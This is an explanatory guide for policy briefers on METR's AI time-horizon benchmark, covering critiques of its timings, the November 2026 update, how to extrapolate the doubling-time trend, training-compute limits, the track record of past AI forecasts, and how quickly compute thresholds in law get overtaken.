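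A forum commenter made the related point that overall scores of 66, 70 and 75 percent translate into much larger gaps between time horizons. This follows from the method. If tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, the range would cover almost 17 doublings, and each doubling of a model's horizon would add at most about 6 percentage points to its score. A rise from 66 to 75 percent would then mean a horizon at least 2.8 times as long. The conversion is legitimate, but it magnifies errors, and a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon by hours.

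### Do errors in the human timings change the slope?

Witkin makes the harshest case against the chart in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that it can't be fixed. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people or AI agents, rarely penalize a single mistake and take place in settings that don't change. METR scored its tasks for "messiness" to capture such differences from real work, and no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Kwa and colleagues reply that performance on messy tasks was lower but improved at a similar pace.

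Witkin also criticizes the timings. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and the original paper had about three successful timings per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. It also paid a bonus for success and another to the fastest person on each task. By Witkin's count, about a third of the main set's task families had public solutions that models could have seen in training. METR checked a narrower group, the 15 percent of tasks in version 1.1 that it counts as public. Leaving them out usually changed 50% horizons by no more than 10 percent, though Opus 4.6's changed by much more.

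METR's main defense is that errors in the timings barely affect the slope. If every task really took half as long as recorded, all the points would move down by the same distance on a log axis and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably not uniform. Experts might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but the short tasks only slightly faster. Correcting for that would make the line less steep.

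Witkin is right in principle, but the effect is limited. METR's longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the shortest times were correct and the longest were 18 times too high, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range would still be about 9 doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would become about 10. Eighteen times is the largest gap METR found between contractors' times and those of its own staff. One of Witkin's examples also suggests an error in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that time would shorten these tasks proportionally more than the long ones and make later growth look faster.

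*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's data to examine the dispute. Witkin was right that METR's intervals had treated the human times as exact. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14 percent, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic timing error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time.

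The long-run slope has therefore held up better than any single horizon estimate. Recent changes in the slope are less certain because the completion times for most of the longest tasks are estimated rather than measured. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI on their own staff's work. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026 was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI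 and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam responds to several objections. The benchmark side of the comparison is converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than measured by METR, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. Anthropic's models may be well ahead of those from the two companies, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

Another objection is that some tasks may be impossible, for instance because a needed file is missing. This could greatly reduce the 80% horizon. If 15 percent of the tasks in the earlier example were impossible, the model would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 71 minutes to 7 minutes, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. Comparisons at 80 percent can therefore exaggerate a difference in ability, although employees care whether a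 job gets done, whatever the reason for failure.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. It estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly two hours, far below the benchmark figure. But if β is between 0.6 and 1 and the mix of tasks was similar in both months, the horizon grew three- to sixfold in those seven months. The evidence that the internal horizon is far below the benchmark figure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it grew slowly.

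### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure." The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

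Results were weaker on work that needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task. The last two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different models or standards, so a briefer should not quote one without the other.

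Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six leading models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

### What to say aloud

A briefer who shows the chart could say:

"This chart shows the length of software tasks that AI models complete about half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. It has reached roughly a working week and has been doubling every few months, though the figure for any one model is very uncertain. Models do worse on messy work that needs judgment, and a 50% chance of success does not mean a task is safe to hand over."

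## Turning a trend line into a forecast

To forecast when a trend will reach a target, a briefer needs a starting value, a doubling time and the assumption that the doubling time will not change. The calculation is short:

months until target = T × log₂(target / starting value)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the time horizon has to double 3.8 times (log₂ 13.9) to reach it. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings from the same starting point.

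| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) |
| 3.6 months | 14 months (April 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |

If the true starting value was 24 hours, the forecast dates for a working month and a working year both come one doubling time earlier. An error in the doubling time matters more for more distant targets. Using 7 months instead of 4 delays the forecast date for a working month by a year and for a working year by almost two.

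Even a short-range forecast can be off by as much if its starting value is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, the low end puts the working month in October 2027 and the high end puts it in July 2026, which has already passed.

The forecast date also depends on the success rate chosen. In the earlier example, the model's 80% horizon was a tenth of its 50% horizon, so reaching the same horizon at 80% success takes 3.3 more doublings, or 13 months at the 4-month rate. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates, so the delay should stay roughly constant.

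### Where METR's doubling times came from

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and re-estimated 14 models. It reported these doubling times:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure uses old estimates for the three earliest models because METR did not retest them. METR rounds 196 days to 7 months, although it is closer to 6.4, and that rounding alone adds two months to the forecast for a working month.

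The estimated doubling time fell from 7 months to about 4, and newspaper readers may have concluded that AI had suddenly sped up. About half of that fall came from starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019, since the newer models had improved faster than the older ones. The rest came mostly from the new tasks, which made the trend line steeper. They lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. For example, between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released two years later, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones.

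METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it probably has a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so a slightly different trend. The 131-day estimate has an interval of 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months.

The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is about 110 days, which is between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again. The lower number is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

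A separate benchmark supports the general pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, for ten leading models. Using a language model's guesses of how long people would need, it put Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, compared with 12 on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks agree much better on how fast time horizons are growing than on how long they are.

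### Which curve to extend

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve. On such a curve, the growth rate falls as the quantity N approaches its ceiling K:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − N/K)

A trend can look steady shortly before it fails. When N is 10 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90 percent of what it was at the start. A doubling time that began at 4 months would have lengthened only to 4.4, well inside METR's interval. But the quantity could double at most 3.3 more times before reaching the ceiling, fewer than the 3.8 doublings that the forecast for a working month needs.

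METR fits an exponential because, for models released from early 2019 to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

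The exponential trend is also an observation rather than a consequence of the method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model never uses release dates, so nothing in it forces the points onto a line. It gives no reason to expect the trend to continue, either.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the January 2026 data and found that they matched it about equally well. They gave very different dates for a 50% horizon of one month:

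| Curve | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law (here, faster than exponential) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | |

Even the exponential date is more than a year later than the one calculated above for a 4-month doubling time. The main reason is apparently that the reanalysis uses a calendar month of about 730 hours, while a working month has 167. The difference is 2.1 doublings, so a forecast of "month-long tasks" needs to include the number of hours.

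A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier AI models badly. When the reanalysis added those models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but none captured the change of pace around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Anyone choosing between the curves therefore has to rely partly on reasons from outside the data.

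Cotra suggests that growth could speed up because long projects are often easier to divide than short ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but several people can often share a month-long software project. If most long projects are made up of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

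*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once that spending takes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the budgets themselves. A 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 suggests that the slowdown had not yet started.

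### What could bend the compute trend

Training compute has more visible limits, because it depends on chips, buildings and time. It has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake one who started earlier. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

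If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6. Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, which would imply a larger drop, to 2.9. Developers could partly make up for this by using more chips or by spreading a run across several data centers.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 6-fold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock of chips will eventually grow at about the same rate as sales. With 2.5 times as many chips each year and runs 1.4 times as long, a developer with a constant share of the world's chips can increase training compute 3.5-fold a year. To reach 5-fold, it has to get more out of each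 chip or put a larger share of the world's chips into one run, and that share can't keep growing forever.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 should already be planned or under construction. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the largest site's computing power will have grown about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026, so a trend of 5-fold growth a year would require developers to combine sites.

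According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the trends in compute, cost and power nevertheless appear set to continue through 2030. Four more years at the current rate of five times a year would multiply training compute by 625, but four years at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by only 39. A briefer who accepts that growth will continue can still show both numbers.

### How recent forecasts turned out

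On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the faster recent trend continued. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks. By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

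That correction may have gone too far. The figure reported in November, roughly a working week, is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below 100 hours, although it comes from a different task suite. In January, the best measured model was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That horizon would reach about 18 hours by December 2026 if it doubled every 7 months, and about 47 hours if it doubled every 4 months. So most of the original error came from the growth rate, while the March guess also relied on a very uncertain new starting point.

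Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too slow. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had the largest errors. Some of the misses were:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
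| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI researchers poorly predicted AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

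Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. They also expect growth in training compute to slow. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high.

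This record does not show that extending a line is safe. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Strictly extending the old 7-month trend would have missed by even more. The forecasts failed because the rate had changed, and it could change again in either direction. The forecasts also covered the same short period and many of the same models, so a dozen that were too low are not a dozen independent tests.

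### How long a compute threshold lasts

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's frontier AI law uses 10²⁶. The second is ten times the first, although the two look close together on a slide. If frontier training compute grows 5 times a year, it takes 1 / log₁₀(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months, to grow tenfold. Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 times a year gives about 20 months at the low end and 15 months at the high end. If growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, it would take about 30 months.

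Suppose a committee sets a threshold at the size of today's largest training run, and the law takes effect two years later. On the current trend, the largest run will be 25 times the threshold by then. A company whose largest run is a tenth the size of the leader's will reach the threshold about 17 months after the leader if it grows at the same pace, so the law will cover it too. The number of covered models can therefore keep rising even if the largest runs stop growing, because other developers are still catching up.

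Better algorithms reduce the compute developers need to get the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, with an interval of 2 to 6. After 17 months at that rate, a training run just under the threshold could match one that would have needed almost five times as much compute at the start. So a fixed threshold gradually covers more models, while the ones it misses become more capable.

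A legislator choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is thus partly choosing how soon the law will apply to a given developer. The review date can matter as much as the threshold. If the committee wants to reconsider the threshold before the frontier grows another tenfold, it would need to schedule the review within about 15 months, the short end of the range.

### A forecast with its conditions

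The best starting point for a forecast made in December 2026 is November's figure of about 40 hours, a working week, rather than February's 12 hours. A working month is then 2.1 doublings away, which would take about 8 months if the doubling time is 4 months and about 14 if it is 7. If the 40 hours could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the range widens to about 4 to 21 months. This range follows from the assumptions and is not a confidence interval.

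The forecast also has to name the kind of work, since the internal company data that Naam compared with the benchmark show far shorter horizons. A briefer could say:

"On METR's software tests, the best AI models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person roughly a working week. That length has doubled about every four months recently and every seven months over the longer run. If growth stays between those rates, models should reach tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. This assumes that developers can keep expanding their computing power and that their training methods keep improving the models. The forecast covers well-specified software work, not whole jobs. We should check it again in mid-2027. If the best models still fail most two-week tasks then, growth has probably slowed to the long-run rate or lower, and we would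 move the forecast toward late 2028 or beyond."
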